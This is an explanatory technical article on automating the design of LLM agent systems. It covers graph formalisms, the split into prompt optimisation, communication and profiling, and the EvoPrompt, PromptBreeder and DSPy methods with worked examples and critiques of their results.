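# Automating the design of LLM agent systems: prompt optimisation, inter-agent communication and agent profiling

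## The parts of an agent system and three ways to automate its design

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent system is a program that handles a task by calling an LLM several times, with different instructions each time, and feeding the output of one call into the next. Engineers designed the early systems by hand, writing the instructions, choosing a role for each call and deciding which other calls' outputs it would see. From 2023 on, researchers also wrote optimisers, programs that make some of these decisions. In February 2025, two papers sorted the optimisers into three categories by the part of the system they change: the wording of the prompts, the communication between agents, or the agents' profiles.

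### The parts, and a running example

The *base model* is the language model that a system calls. None of the methods below needs to change its weights, the numbers set by training, though the prompt optimiser DSPy can also fine-tune (further train) small models. A *prompt* is the text given to the base model before the task input. *Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a sentence that defines a role, further instructions such as "think step by step", and optional *demonstrations*, worked examples of an input with its output. An *agent* is a base model with its own prompt and one job. It may also have tools, such as a calculator or a code interpreter, and a memory of earlier messages. A *multi-agent system* is several agents that pass messages to one another to produce one answer.

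A system that answers school maths word problems might have three agents. A solver works out the problem, a checker goes over the working, and a summariser prints the final number. All three can run on the same base model.

| Agent | Profile | Main instruction in its prompt | Tools | Input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver | Maths teacher | Work step by step and end with a number | None | The problem |
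| Checker | Strict examiner | Redo every calculation and list the errors | Calculator | The problem and the solver's working |
| Summariser | Editor | Print one number and nothing else | None | The problem, the working and the checker's report |

Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 5 pencils to each of its 31 pupils, and the system must work out how many are left. The right answer is 168 − 155 = 13. The solver miscalculates 14 × 12 as 158 and answers 3. The checker redoes the multiplication with its calculator and returns 168 and 13. The summariser's prompt does not cover what to do when the two answers differ, so the system may still output 3. Someone could fix this by adding an instruction to the summariser's prompt, by withholding the solver's raw working from the summariser, or by changing the summariser's role from editor to judge. These repairs correspond to prompt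 optimisation, inter-agent communication and agent profiling, respectively.

Each agent in the table has a *profile* (also called a persona or role), which describes its role, expertise and duties. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), a system that imitates a software company, builds each agent's profile from fields for its name, profile, goal and constraints. The base model receives this only as text, normally near the top of the prompt, so rewriting a profile also rewrites the prompt. Profiles can also be used outside the prompt. MetaGPT's agents use theirs to select messages from a shared pool, and *G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) turns each role description into a vector, from which a neural network works out which agents should be connected.

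### The system as a graph

The usual notation for all this is a directed graph $G=(V,E)$. Each node $v_i$ is an agent, and an edge $(v_i,v_j)$ means that the output of $v_i$ becomes part of the input of $v_j$. With the parts named above, an agent is

$$v_i=(M_i,\;p_i,\;r_i,\;T_i),$$

where $M_i$ is its base model, $p_i$ its prompt, $r_i$ its profile and $T_i$ its tools. Given a query $q$, it produces the output

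$$o_i=v_i\big(q,\{o_j:(v_j,v_i)\in E\}\big).$$

The edges form the *communication graph*, or topology. If the solver is agent 1, the checker agent 2 and the summariser agent 3, a matrix can hold the whole communication graph of the example, with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ wherever agent $i$ sends its output to agent $j$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

An agent can run only after every agent whose output it needs, so the only possible order here is solver, checker, summariser. Adding an edge from the checker back to the solver, so that the solver could correct its mistake, would create a loop, and no order would then satisfy the rule. Zhang and colleagues instead run the agents for several rounds. Each agent keeps a record of what has happened so far, so the solver can respond to the checker's complaint in the next round. At the end of a round, an aggregation step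 turns the agents' outputs into one answer by taking a majority vote, letting one chosen agent decide, or using the last agent's output, as in the example.

Papers differ in what they put in a node, and this matters because an optimiser can change only what its notation includes. In *G-Designer*, a node holds a base model, a role, a state (the record just mentioned) and a set of plugins. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which searches for whole workflows, gives a node a model, a prompt, an output format and a temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Its nodes have no separate slot for a profile. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the system MaAS, lets a single node stand for an "operator", which may itself be a debate among several agents.

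### The design problem

With a graph in hand, the problem of design takes one line:

$$G^{*}=\underset{G\in\mathcal{S}}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D}u\big(G(q),a\big).$$

$D$ is a set of tasks with their correct answers, for instance 100 word problems. The function $u$ is the *metric*, which here gives 1 if the printed number is right and 0 if it is wrong. A system that gets 81 of the 100 right scores 0.81, and the optimiser ranks it above one that scores 0.78. The *evaluator* is whatever applies the metric. For word problems it can be an answer key, and for other tasks it can be a set of program tests, a person or another language model.

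$\mathcal{S}$ is the *search space*, the set of designs that a method can reach. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes any method of this kind by its search space, search algorithm and evaluation function. Its example of a narrow search space is PromptBreeder, which changes the text of prompts but not the workflow, so it would never add a second checker in the maths example, however long it ran.

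The objective can include cost as well as accuracy. In the MaAS paper, Zhang and colleagues maximise the expected value of $U-\lambda C$, where $U$ is the performance on a query, $C$ is the cost of answering it, mostly in tokens (the word fragments that model providers bill by), and $\lambda$ is the weight given to cost. If a second checker lifted accuracy in the example from 0.81 to 0.83 but raised $\lambda C$ by more than 0.02, the optimiser would keep the smaller team. Zhang and colleagues also look for a distribution over graphs that depends on the query, so that an easy sum can go to one agent and a hard one to a team. Part of the design then happens at *run time*, while the system answers real queries, and the rest at *design time*, while the optimiser tries out candidates on $D$.

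The formula is hard to solve. Three agents allow six directed links and so $2^6=64$ different graphs, while ten agents allow 90 links and about $10^{27}$ graphs. Each graph can be combined with an unlimited number of possible prompts. An optimiser also cannot follow a gradient through the system, as ordinary neural-network training does, because the prompts are words and the tools are black boxes. It has to run each candidate and score it, which takes at least 300 model calls on 100 problems with three agents.

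It is also hard to tell which agent caused a wrong answer, because the answer key contains only the number 13, not what the checker should have written. Zhou and colleagues give this as a main reason why prompt optimisation, which is fairly straightforward for a single call, becomes hard in a multi-agent system. The intermediate outputs have no correct answers to compare them with, and the signal from the final score gets weaker as the number of agents grows.

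### Design by hand

The systems that later papers cite as hand-made date from 2023. In *CAMEL*, by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, a person supplies an idea and picks two roles. In the paper's main example, the idea is a trading bot for the stock market and the roles are a Python programmer and a stock trader. One agent makes the idea more specific, then the trader gives instructions and the programmer carries them out until the trader declares the task done. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves. In early trials the agents swapped roles, repeated instructions back to each other and got stuck in endless loops of messages, so the prompt templates contain lines such as "Never flip roles!" Li and colleagues call the engineering of such prompts "non-trivial".

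AutoGen, from Microsoft Research and several universities, is a toolkit for building such systems. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer first defines a set of agents with particular capabilities and roles, then programs how they converse. Its system for maths problems has two agents, one that writes solutions and one that runs the code in them and sends back the result. MetaGPT goes furthest in copying human organisation. Hong and colleagues gave it five roles (product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer) and a fixed sequence taken from the standard operating procedures of software firms. They found that free conversation between agents leads to idle chatter and errors, so the agents hand over documents and diagrams in set formats.

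None of these is entirely hand-made. Li and colleagues had a language model invent roles and ideas to produce conversations in bulk, and AutoGen has a group-chat manager that picks the next speaker while the system runs. But people still made most of the design decisions, and there were several reasons to automate them.

One problem with hand-written prompts was brittleness. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, compare writing prompts by trial and error to setting a classifier's weights by hand, and point out that a prompt found this way may not carry over to another base model or another kind of data. In a chain of agents, a small change of wording can damage one agent's output, and Zhou and colleagues expect the damage to compound when the next agent builds on that output.

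The right design also depends on the task. In *G-Designer*, Zhang and colleagues found that four GPT-4 agents arranged in a plain chain did about as well as in a much more complex graph on high-school biology questions, using about a fifteenth of the tokens, but clearly worse on college mathematics. A designer who uses one arrangement for everything will therefore waste tokens on some questions or fail at others, and trying out arrangements by hand for each new task takes a lot of work.

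Hu and colleagues also draw on the history of computer vision, where learned features replaced ones that researchers designed by hand. They expect agent systems to go the same way. The analogy was a good reason to try automating agent design, but it is imperfect because the vision networks learned by gradient descent, which agent systems do not allow. Practice has also changed more slowly than the argument would suggest. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) still describes the design of multi-agent systems as largely a matter of practitioners' heuristics.

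### The three categories

The MaAS paper briefly reviews earlier attempts at automation under the headings "Prompt Optimization", "Inter-agent Communication" and "Agent Profiling". *EvoFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same month on evolving whole workflows, uses nearly the same list but calls the second heading "Inter-agent Topology" and the third "Agent Persona/Profile".

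| Category | Methods in both lists | Only in the MaAS list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt optimisation | PromptBreeder, DSPy | EvoPrompt |
| Inter-agent communication | GPTSwarm, DyLAN, EvoMAC, G-Designer | AgentPrune |
| Agent profiling | AgentVerse, EvoAgent | AutoAgents |

The two lists are not independent, because Guibin Zhang is the first author of both papers and of *G-Designer*, which appears in both. Neither paper argues for the categories or defines them in more than a phrase. Both use them to organise earlier work before presenting something new. *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) still adopted the split four months later, with almost the same members.

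In the maths example, prompt optimisation would change only the wording of the three prompts, for instance by giving the summariser a rule for disagreements or the solver a few worked problems. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), which tests such methods, includes this restriction in the instruction that generates its starting prompts: "Do not change the topology, tools, number of agents, or aggregation rule."

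Work on inter-agent communication would change the matrix $A$, for instance by deleting the link from solver to summariser so that the summariser receives only checked working. Agent profiling would change which agents are on the team, for instance by replacing the all-purpose checker with one agent that checks the arithmetic and another that checks whether the solver read the question correctly.

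Other papers divide the field differently. *AFlow* (Zhang and colleagues, October 2024) divides it into the optimisation of prompts, hyperparameters (settings chosen in advance) and whole workflows. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) has only two classes, prompts and topology, and puts AutoAgents under prompts. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods first by whether they settle the system's structure before deployment or at run time, and then by what they change. The MaAS paper even lists AgentVerse as both hand-made and automated.

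The paper also separates out a few methods, including AFlow, that search over several parts of a system at once. The other methods are in categories named for the part they are supposed to change. Readers have to look at how a method works to find out what it actually automates and what it leaves fixed for a person to decide.

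## Evolving the wording of a prompt: EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder

EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder, both from September 2023, automate one design decision, the wording of a prompt. A person still chooses the base model, supplies questions with known answers and decides how to score the output. Both search for better wording with evolutionary algorithms, which are old methods for problems where no gradient is available.

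The procedure starts with a *population*, a set of different prompts for the same job. The optimiser runs each prompt on a set of labelled examples and uses its accuracy as its *fitness*. It then makes new prompts from the existing ones, scores them, discards the weaker prompts and repeats the process. For the solver in the maths example, the population might be ten ways of saying "work step by step and end with a number", and the labelled examples might be 200 word problems with an answer key.

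Generating new prompts used to be difficult because classical evolutionary algorithms alter each element of a solution independently, and a sentence altered this way soon stops making sense. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead asks a language model, in plain English, to combine two prompts or reword one, and the model returns a readable instruction. The method needs only a model's text input and output, so it works on commercial models whose weights are private.

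### APE and OPRO

Language models were already writing prompts before EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from 2022, shows a model example inputs and outputs and asks it to infer the instruction. It scores the candidate instructions and can then ask for variations on the best ones. According to *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), APE's developers saw quality level off after three rounds and gave up on repeating the process.

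Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO) came out in the same month as EvoPrompt and PromptBreeder. It gives a model a description of the task, some examples and the earlier prompts with their scores, and asks for a new prompt. One prompt it produced, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems.

Fernando and colleagues attribute APE's plateau to a loss of diversity. If every new prompt is a paraphrase of the current best one, the search soon runs out of new variations to try. Keeping a population of prompts is meant to prevent this, because a mediocre prompt may contain a phrase that is useful later.

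### EvoPrompt

EvoPrompt keeps ten prompts and runs for ten rounds. The initial prompts are a mix of hand-written prompts from earlier research and variations written by a language model. GPT-3.5 writes all the new prompts, whichever base model will use them. Guo and colleagues tried two evolutionary algorithms.

In the genetic version, the optimiser draws two parents at random, and a prompt with score $s_i$ has the probability

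$$p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j}$$

of being drawn. Take a made-up population of three prompts for the solver:

| Prompt | Score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work step by step and end with a number. | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| Write an equation for the problem, then solve it. | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Answer the question carefully. | 0.65 | 0.325 |

Suppose the draw picks the first two. *Crossover* merges them into "Write an equation for the problem, solve it step by step and end with a number." *Mutation* then rewords the result, perhaps to "Turn the problem into an equation, solve it line by line and finish with one number." The optimiser makes as many new prompts as there are old ones, so it makes two more. If the three new prompts score 0.78, 0.62 and 0.58, the next population is the best three of the six, which score 0.78, 0.75 and 0.65.

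The weighted draw has little effect, since a prompt scoring 0.75 is only slightly more likely to become a parent than one scoring 0.60. When Guo and colleagues chose parents with equal probability instead, the average score over two tasks fell only from 48.17 to 47.50. Most of the selection pressure probably comes from discarding low-scoring prompts at the end of each round.

The second version imitates *differential evolution*, an algorithm that normally works on lists of numbers. It takes each member $x$ of the population in turn and builds a rival for it from three others:

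$$y=a+F(b-c).$$

With $a=(2,5)$, $b=(4,1)$, $c=(3,3)$ and $F=0.5$, the difference $b-c$ is $(1,-2)$. Adding half of it, $(0.5,-1)$, to $a$ gives $y=(2.5,4)$. Crossover then mixes $y$ with $x$. If $x=(1,6)$, the child might take its first number from $y$ and its second from $x$, giving $(2.5,6)$. The child replaces $x$ only if it scores higher.

Guo and colleagues had the language model carry out the same steps in words. Let $b$ be "Solve the problem step by step and give a number" and $c$ be "Solve the problem with an equation and give a number". The model first finds the parts that differ, "step by step" and "with an equation", and rewords them, say to "one line at a time" and "using a formula". It then works the reworded parts into the best prompt found so far, which serves as $a$. If that prompt is "Read the question twice, work carefully and print the answer", the result could be "Read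 the question twice, work one line at a time and print the answer". Finally, the model mixes this result with $x$, the prompt under challenge. If $x$ is "Find the answer to this word problem and check the arithmetic", the child might be "Read this word problem twice, work one line at a time and check the arithmetic".

The analogy is loose, because the verbal version has nothing corresponding to $F$, and swapping $b$ and $c$ in it hardly matters. The method changes only the differences because every prompt in the population has survived some selection, so whatever two of them share is probably worth keeping. Guo and colleagues tested this on Subj, a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. When the model could reword the whole of both prompts, accuracy fell from 75.55% to 69.87%. Using a random prompt in place of the best one lowered accuracy by about as much.

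They evaluated EvoPrompt on 31 datasets covering classification, summarisation, simplification and the reasoning puzzles of BIG-Bench Hard. The base models were Alpaca-7b, a small open model, and GPT-3.5. The seven classification tasks, all on Alpaca-7b, came out as follows (accuracy in per cent):

| Task | Hand-written prompt | APE | EvoPrompt, genetic | EvoPrompt, differential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
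| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.68 | 93.45 | 95.13 | 94.75 |
| CR (sentiment) | 91.40 | 91.13 | 91.27 | 91.40 |
| MR (sentiment) | 88.75 | 89.98 | 90.07 | 90.22 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five grades) | 42.90 | 46.32 | 49.91 | 49.89 |
| AG's News (topic) | 70.63 | 71.76 | 72.81 | 73.82 |
| TREC (type of question) | 50.60 | 58.73 | 64.00 | 63.73 |
| Subj (subjectivity) | 49.75 | 64.18 | 70.55 | 75.55 |
| Average, as published | 71.07 | 73.80 | 76.25 | 77.05 |

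The published average for the hand-written prompts does not match the seven scores in its column, which average 69.67. Using the corrected average, the gain from differential evolution is 7.4 points instead of 6.0. Half of that gain comes from Subj and another quarter from TREC. Subj has two labels, and the hand-written prompt did no better than chance, so there was a lot of room for improvement. On the two-way sentiment tasks, where Alpaca already scored around 90%, evolution added 0 to 1.5 points.

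The winning prompts do not always describe the task well. The task in TREC is to sort a question into one of six types, such as "Human" or "Location". The best evolved prompt muddles the types and ends by asking for answers "understandable for non-native English speakers", yet it scored 68.00%, compared with 50.60% for the clear hand-written one. Guo and colleagues also put one worked example of each type before every test question, so Alpaca could pick up the labels from those examples.

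On BIG-Bench Hard, with GPT-3.5, the differential evolution version of EvoPrompt beat "Let's think step by step" by 3.5 points on average over 22 tasks, and by 25 points on the task with the largest gain. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 only once per task, to save money, and took the 50 questions that guided each search from that task's test set. If those questions stayed in the final scoring, the gains are somewhat overstated.

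A run with $N$ prompts, $T$ rounds and $|D|$ labelled examples takes $N\cdot T\cdot(1+|D|)$ LLM calls. For classification that is $10\times10\times201=20{,}100$, of which only 100 write new prompts and the rest score them. Guo and colleagues counted between 4.2 and 6.75 million tokens per run before the scores settled. In *CAPO*, Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025) priced such a run at about $34 on GPT-4.1 and $300 on Claude Opus 4.

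### PromptBreeder

In EvoPrompt, the instructions for combining and rewording prompts never change. PromptBreeder, by Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind, evolves these instructions as well. Each member of its population, called a unit, holds *task-prompts* (usually two), which the base model uses to answer questions, and one *mutation-prompt*, an instruction for rewriting task-prompts. The base model first receives a question with the first task-prompt and writes out some working. It then receives that working with the second task-prompt and gives the final answer.

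With $P$ for a task-prompt, $M$ for a mutation-prompt and $+$ for joining two pieces of text, a new task-prompt is

$$P'=\mathrm{LLM}(M+P).$$

A fixed *hyper-mutation prompt* $H$, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", does the same for the mutation-prompts:

$$M'=\mathrm{LLM}(H+M).$$

For GSM8K, the person running the search supplies the description "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". If $P$ is this description and the mutation-prompt $M$ asks for the instruction to be explained as a good teacher would explain it to a child, then $P'$ might be "Read the story, find out what it asks for and write that number". Applying $H$ to $M$ might produce "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child", which appeared as a mutation-prompt in one of the GSM8K runs.

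PromptBreeder generates its first task-prompts from the problem description, so none have to be written by hand. It combines the description with a random mutation-prompt and a random "thinking style" from a stock list, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?", and has the model continue the text. Some of the starting prompts for GSM8K were sensible, but one was "Do NOT use words to write your answer."

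Selection works by *binary tournament*. The optimiser picks two units at random and scores both on 100 questions drawn from the training set. A mutated copy of the higher-scoring unit then replaces the other. A generation consists of 25 such contests among 50 units.

Fernando and colleagues count nine mutation operators in five classes, but describe ten. The last column below shows how often a child scored higher than its parent on GSM8K, where they report it.

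| Class | Operator | How it makes a new prompt | Child better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Zero-order | Asks for a list of 100 hints on the problem and takes the first | 12% (both direct operators) |
| Direct | First-order | Applies the unit's mutation-prompt to its task-prompt | |
| Estimation of distribution | Plain | Shows the model the current prompts, minus near-duplicates, and asks it to continue the list | 10.7% |
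| Estimation of distribution | Rank and index | The same, with the prompts in order of fitness | 12.7% |
| Estimation of distribution | Lineage | Shows past winners from the unit's ancestry, oldest first | 26% |
| Hyper-mutation | Zero-order | Writes a fresh mutation-prompt from the problem description and a thinking style, then applies it | 42% |
| Hyper-mutation | First-order | Rewrites the mutation-prompt using $H$, then applies it | 23% |
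| Lamarckian | From working to prompt | Shows a correct piece of working and asks what the instruction was | 6.3% |
| Crossover and shuffling | Prompt crossover | Swaps in a task-prompt from another unit, with 10% probability | Not reported |
| Crossover and shuffling | Context shuffling | Replaces some of the worked examples that go with the prompt | Not reported |

PromptBreeder's rank-and-index operator lists the best prompts last because, in early trials, the model mostly imitated the last items on a list. The model is deliberately told that the list runs from best to worst, and this contradiction made its suggestions more varied. The Lamarckian operator is named after the old theory that animals pass on what they acquire during life, because it feeds a successful answer back into the prompt that later units inherit.

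The 42% for zero-order hyper-mutation is weak evidence for evolving the mutation-prompts, because scores on 100 random questions vary a lot and a child exactly as good as its parent would often score higher by luck. The most successful mutation-prompt in a GSM8K run, which improved a task-prompt 24% of the time, was also almost identical to the fixed prompt $H$, so evolution in that run had not found a better way of rewriting prompts than the one the researchers started with.

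On GSM8K, with Google's PaLM 2-L as the base model, PromptBreeder reached 83.9% without worked examples. On the same model, OPRO's prompt scored 80.2%, APE's 77.9% and the best hand-designed competitor, Plan-and-Solve, 60.5%. PromptBreeder's winning first task-prompt, which a person writing instructions would be unlikely to think of, was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. The second was empty. PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions, so it mostly continued whatever text it received. The first prompt may have worked so well because, in ordinary documents, a heading like that often comes just before a worked answer.

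Other winning prompts were stranger, such as the second prompt for AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems: "You know what's cool? A million dollars." When PromptBreeder could also evolve worked examples, the task-prompts often drifted into nonsense, and Fernando and colleagues found that most of the performance came from the examples.

PromptBreeder evolved longer and more readable prompts for hate-speech classification. It started from the description "Determine whether a text contains hate speech", which scored 80% as a prompt on its own, and produced two prompts that define hate speech and list criteria for spotting it. Together they scored 89%.

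Fernando and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a smaller population of 10 and 200 evaluations. Nearly every removal worsened results on the maths tasks. The largest loss came from starting every unit with the bare problem description instead of a varied rewording of it. One component, drawing the first mutation-prompts at random from the stock list, made results worse on GSM8K. When they replaced the hate-speech task's description with the uninformative "Solve the Problem", the full method still reached 81.6%, but this fell to 64.6% without the Lamarckian operator. That operator had the lowest success rate on GSM8K but was the most important one here, presumably because correct answers were the only remaining clue to what the task was.

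All this takes far more calls than EvoPrompt. With 50 units, 20 to 30 generations, 100 questions per evaluation and two calls per question, a run takes

$$50\times(20\text{ to }30)\times100\times2=200{,}000\text{ to }300{,}000\text{ calls},$$

if the optimiser scores every unit once in each generation. An appendix to *Promptbreeder* gives 1,000 to 2,000 evaluations for a typical run, which makes 200,000 to 400,000 calls, or ten to twenty times as many as EvoPrompt needs for a classification task. The calls that write new prompts add perhaps a thousand.

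### Noise and overfitting

Both methods need labelled examples. EvoPrompt used 200 per classification task. PromptBreeder draws from a whole training set. Four of the maths datasets had no training set, so Fernando and colleagues set aside half of the questions for training.

The scores are also noisy. If a prompt's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/100}$, or 4 points. If two prompts have true accuracies of 82% and 80%, and each is scored on its own random 100 questions, the better one wins the tournament only about 64% of the time. Because the optimiser tries hundreds of prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, it favours lucky prompts as well as good ones.

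*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) measured this effect in 17 optimisation runs that changed the prompt. The average gain was 7.9 points on the examples that guided the search but 5.2 on new ones, so about a third of it did not carry over. The gap was small on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark (2.9 against 2.6 points), and larger on the other benchmarks (15.0 against 8.9).

With fewer evaluations, the scores become unreliable. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.20 between candidate prompts' scores during search and their scores on unseen questions. The winning prompt still beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, then differed by 8.34 points on 120 others. With 24 examples, one answer changes the score by more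 than four points, so a tie is little help in judging which set is better.

A prompt can also do well on new questions of the same kind and fail on slightly different ones. According to *TextReg* (2026), this tends to happen as the prompt grows longer and collects narrow rules that suit particular examples. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) compared edits from several optimisers and found that a prompt that does best on one benchmark often doesn't help on another, whichever base model is used. Edits that made prompts more complex were associated with worse results in maths and on questions that need several linked facts, while step-by-step instructions were associated with better results in logic. These are correlations, so the edits may not be the cause.

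The change of base model matters too. PromptBreeder's "SOLUTION" suited a model that continues text, and there is little reason to expect it to suit one trained to follow instructions. *p1* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompts optimised for one model sometimes carried over to related models. A prompt therefore needs to be tested again when the base model is replaced, and a new search may be necessary.

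### Results on newer models

EvoPrompt still worked on the open models of 2025. Zehle and colleagues ran the genetic version with three of these models on five tasks. The average score rose from 69.9% with the starting prompts to 74.6% with the best evolved prompts on Llama-3.3-70B, from 66.1% to 75.1% on Qwen2.5-32B, and from 62.2% to 70.9% on Mistral-Small-24B.

The paper's own method, CAPO, which builds on EvoPrompt, did better in most cases and averaged 82.9%, 79.2% and 77.3%. It adds worked examples to the prompts and penalises length. Because scoring used 97% of the input tokens in the paper's runs, CAPO also tests prompts on small blocks of questions and drops the clearly weaker ones early, which saved 44% of the evaluations. On GSM8K with Llama, EvoPrompt's search for better wording raised the score from 44.3% for the starting prompts to 50.9%. CAPO scored 59.2% without worked examples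 and 73.7% with them, so a couple of well-chosen examples helped more than the search for better wording.

Zehle and colleagues also found that EvoPrompt can fail completely when it starts from general-purpose prompts that do not mention the task. On AG News, a version of the news-topic task above, it stayed at 23.2% throughout because Llama never produced a valid label. The search does not give the labels to the model that writes the prompts, so if no starting prompt names them, crossover and mutation are unlikely to produce them. CAPO, which includes a short task description in its requests for new prompts, reached 89.3% from the same kind of start. PromptBreeder's problem description should offer similar protection.

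Optimising prompts may bring little gain on the strongest recent models. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) tested four kinds of optimiser on qwen3.8-flash, a model that reasons at length before answering. One was an evolutionary search over prompts divided into parts such as role, constraints and output format, though the study did not include EvoPrompt or PromptBreeder. None of the four gave a significant gain over the unoptimised prompt. The model already answered all 60 competition maths problems correctly. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, one optimiser proposed changes for 28 rounds and none was good enough to keep.

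Some runs made performance worse. When the evolutionary search started from a prompt built by fixed rules about the model's strengths and weaknesses, three of five runs on a financial-analysis task ended near the bottom of the scale. The mean score was 0.31, compared with 0.67 for the plain prompt.

Yang and Li conclude that a better prompt can fix misunderstandings about format and instructions, but cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks or stop the token limit from cutting off an answer. Their main tasks had only 20 held-out examples each, so the experiments could have missed modest gains. The GPQA result is more reliable because it is based on 190 questions.

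The one clear exception was GPT-6. Yang and Li report that GEPA, an optimiser in which a language model rewrites prompts after looking at failures, raised GPT-6's financial-analysis score by 0.14, although the two scores they print, 0.7039 and 0.8914, differ by 0.19. They attribute about 0.035 of the gain to the optimiser working out the scoring rules from its failures and writing them into the prompt, and the rest to better instructions. The part that came from learning the scoring rules would disappear under a different metric.

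Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that in PromptBreeder "the topology of prompting remains fixed" and that the system never invents new ways of scoring. EvoPrompt has the same limits. Later methods relaxed some of them. DSPy can tune the prompts of several connected calls together, and EvoAgent applies crossover and mutation to whole agents, including their roles.

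## Optimising the prompts of a whole pipeline: DSPy

EvoPrompt can score a prompt directly because the prompt's output is the answer. In a pipeline of model calls, the answer key covers only the last output, so an optimiser has to infer from the final answers how much the checker's prompt matters.

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, call this the credit-assignment problem. Suppose an optimiser rewrites all three prompts of the maths team and accuracy rises from 0.81 to 0.84. The new checker prompt may have added five points and the new solver prompt lost two, but the score shows only the net gain. Changing one prompt at a time doesn't fully solve this. If the summariser ignores the checker's report, even a much better checker prompt won't raise the score, so the optimiser discards it. Trying every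 combination takes too many model calls, since ten candidate prompts for each of three agents make 1,000 combinations, or 300,000 calls on 100 problems.

DSPy, a framework that Khattab and colleagues released in 2023, avoids part of the problem by running the whole pipeline many times and treating every step of a successful run as a correct worked example.

### Signatures, modules and teleprompters

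DSPy is a Python library, and a pipeline in it is an ordinary program. This is the maths team, without the checker's calculator:

```python
class MathsTeam(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.solve = dspy.Predict("problem -> working")
        self.check = dspy.Predict("problem, working -> report")
        self.summarise = dspy.Predict("problem, working, report -> answer")

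    def forward(self, problem):
        w = self.solve(problem=problem).working
        r = self.check(problem=problem, working=w).report
        return self.summarise(problem=problem, working=w, report=r)

def right_number(example, pred, trace=None):
    return pred.answer == example.answer

teleprompter = dspy.BootstrapFewShot(metric=right_number)
compiled_team = teleprompter.compile(MathsTeam(), trainset=problems)
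```

The string `problem, working -> report` is a *signature*. It specifies the inputs and outputs, but not the wording of the prompt. DSPy builds the prompt from the field names, so `english_document -> french_translation` produces a request for a translation. A developer can add an instruction or describe the fields, but usually doesn't.

A *module* turns a signature into a function that the program can call. The basic module, `Predict`, holds the signature, the choice of base model and an initially empty list of demonstrations. Each call formats a prompt, sends it to the base model and splits the reply into the output fields. Other modules package known prompting techniques. `ChainOfThought` adds a reasoning field before the answer, and `ReAct` lets the model use tools, such as a search engine, in a loop. To make the summariser reason before it answers, a developer only has to replace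 its `Predict` with `ChainOfThought`.

In DSPy, an optimiser is called a *teleprompter*, from prompting "at a distance". It takes the program, a training set and a metric, and returns the program with its parameters filled in. Khattab and colleagues call this compiling. The training set normally needs labels only for the final output.

### What the compiler does

Compiling can have three stages: generating candidates, selecting among them and changing the program itself.

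In the first stage, the compiler finds every `Predict` in the program and collects possible demonstrations for it. `BootstrapFewShot` runs the uncompiled program on the training problems and records the input and output of every module. This record is a *trace*. If $\Phi(x)$ is the program's output for the input $x$, $x'$ is the label and $\mu$ is the metric, the teleprompter keeps the trace when

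$$\mu(\Phi(x),x')\ge\lambda$$

for some threshold $\lambda$. With a right-or-wrong metric, this means keeping the traces that end in the right answer.

The run on the pencil problem ended in 3, so the teleprompter throws the whole trace away. Suppose the next problem is about a baker who fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 of them, and the program correctly prints 18. Each module then gets a demonstration:

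| Module | Input in the demonstration | Output in the demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `solve` | The problem | 6 × 8 = 48, and 48 − 30 = 18 |
| `check` | The problem and the working | Both calculations are right |
| `summarise` | The problem, the working and the report | 18 |

The compiler has made three worked examples from the only label in the data, the number 18. These *bootstrapped demonstrations* go into the prompts of their modules, where they show the base model what useful working or a useful report looks like.

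The method assumes that a right answer means every step was right, which isn't always true. If the summariser had followed the checker on the pencil problem and printed 13, the trace would have passed the metric, and the solver's "14 × 12 = 158" would have become a demonstration of correct working. DSPy lets a metric examine the trace as well as the answer, so a stricter metric can catch some of these cases.

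The program also has to solve some training examples, or there are no successful traces to use as demonstrations. Khattab and colleagues found that a well-divided program usually solves at least a few. If the first round gives poor demonstrations, the compiled program can serve as the *teacher* for a second round, where its traces become the new demonstrations. The teacher can also be a larger program running on a stronger model.

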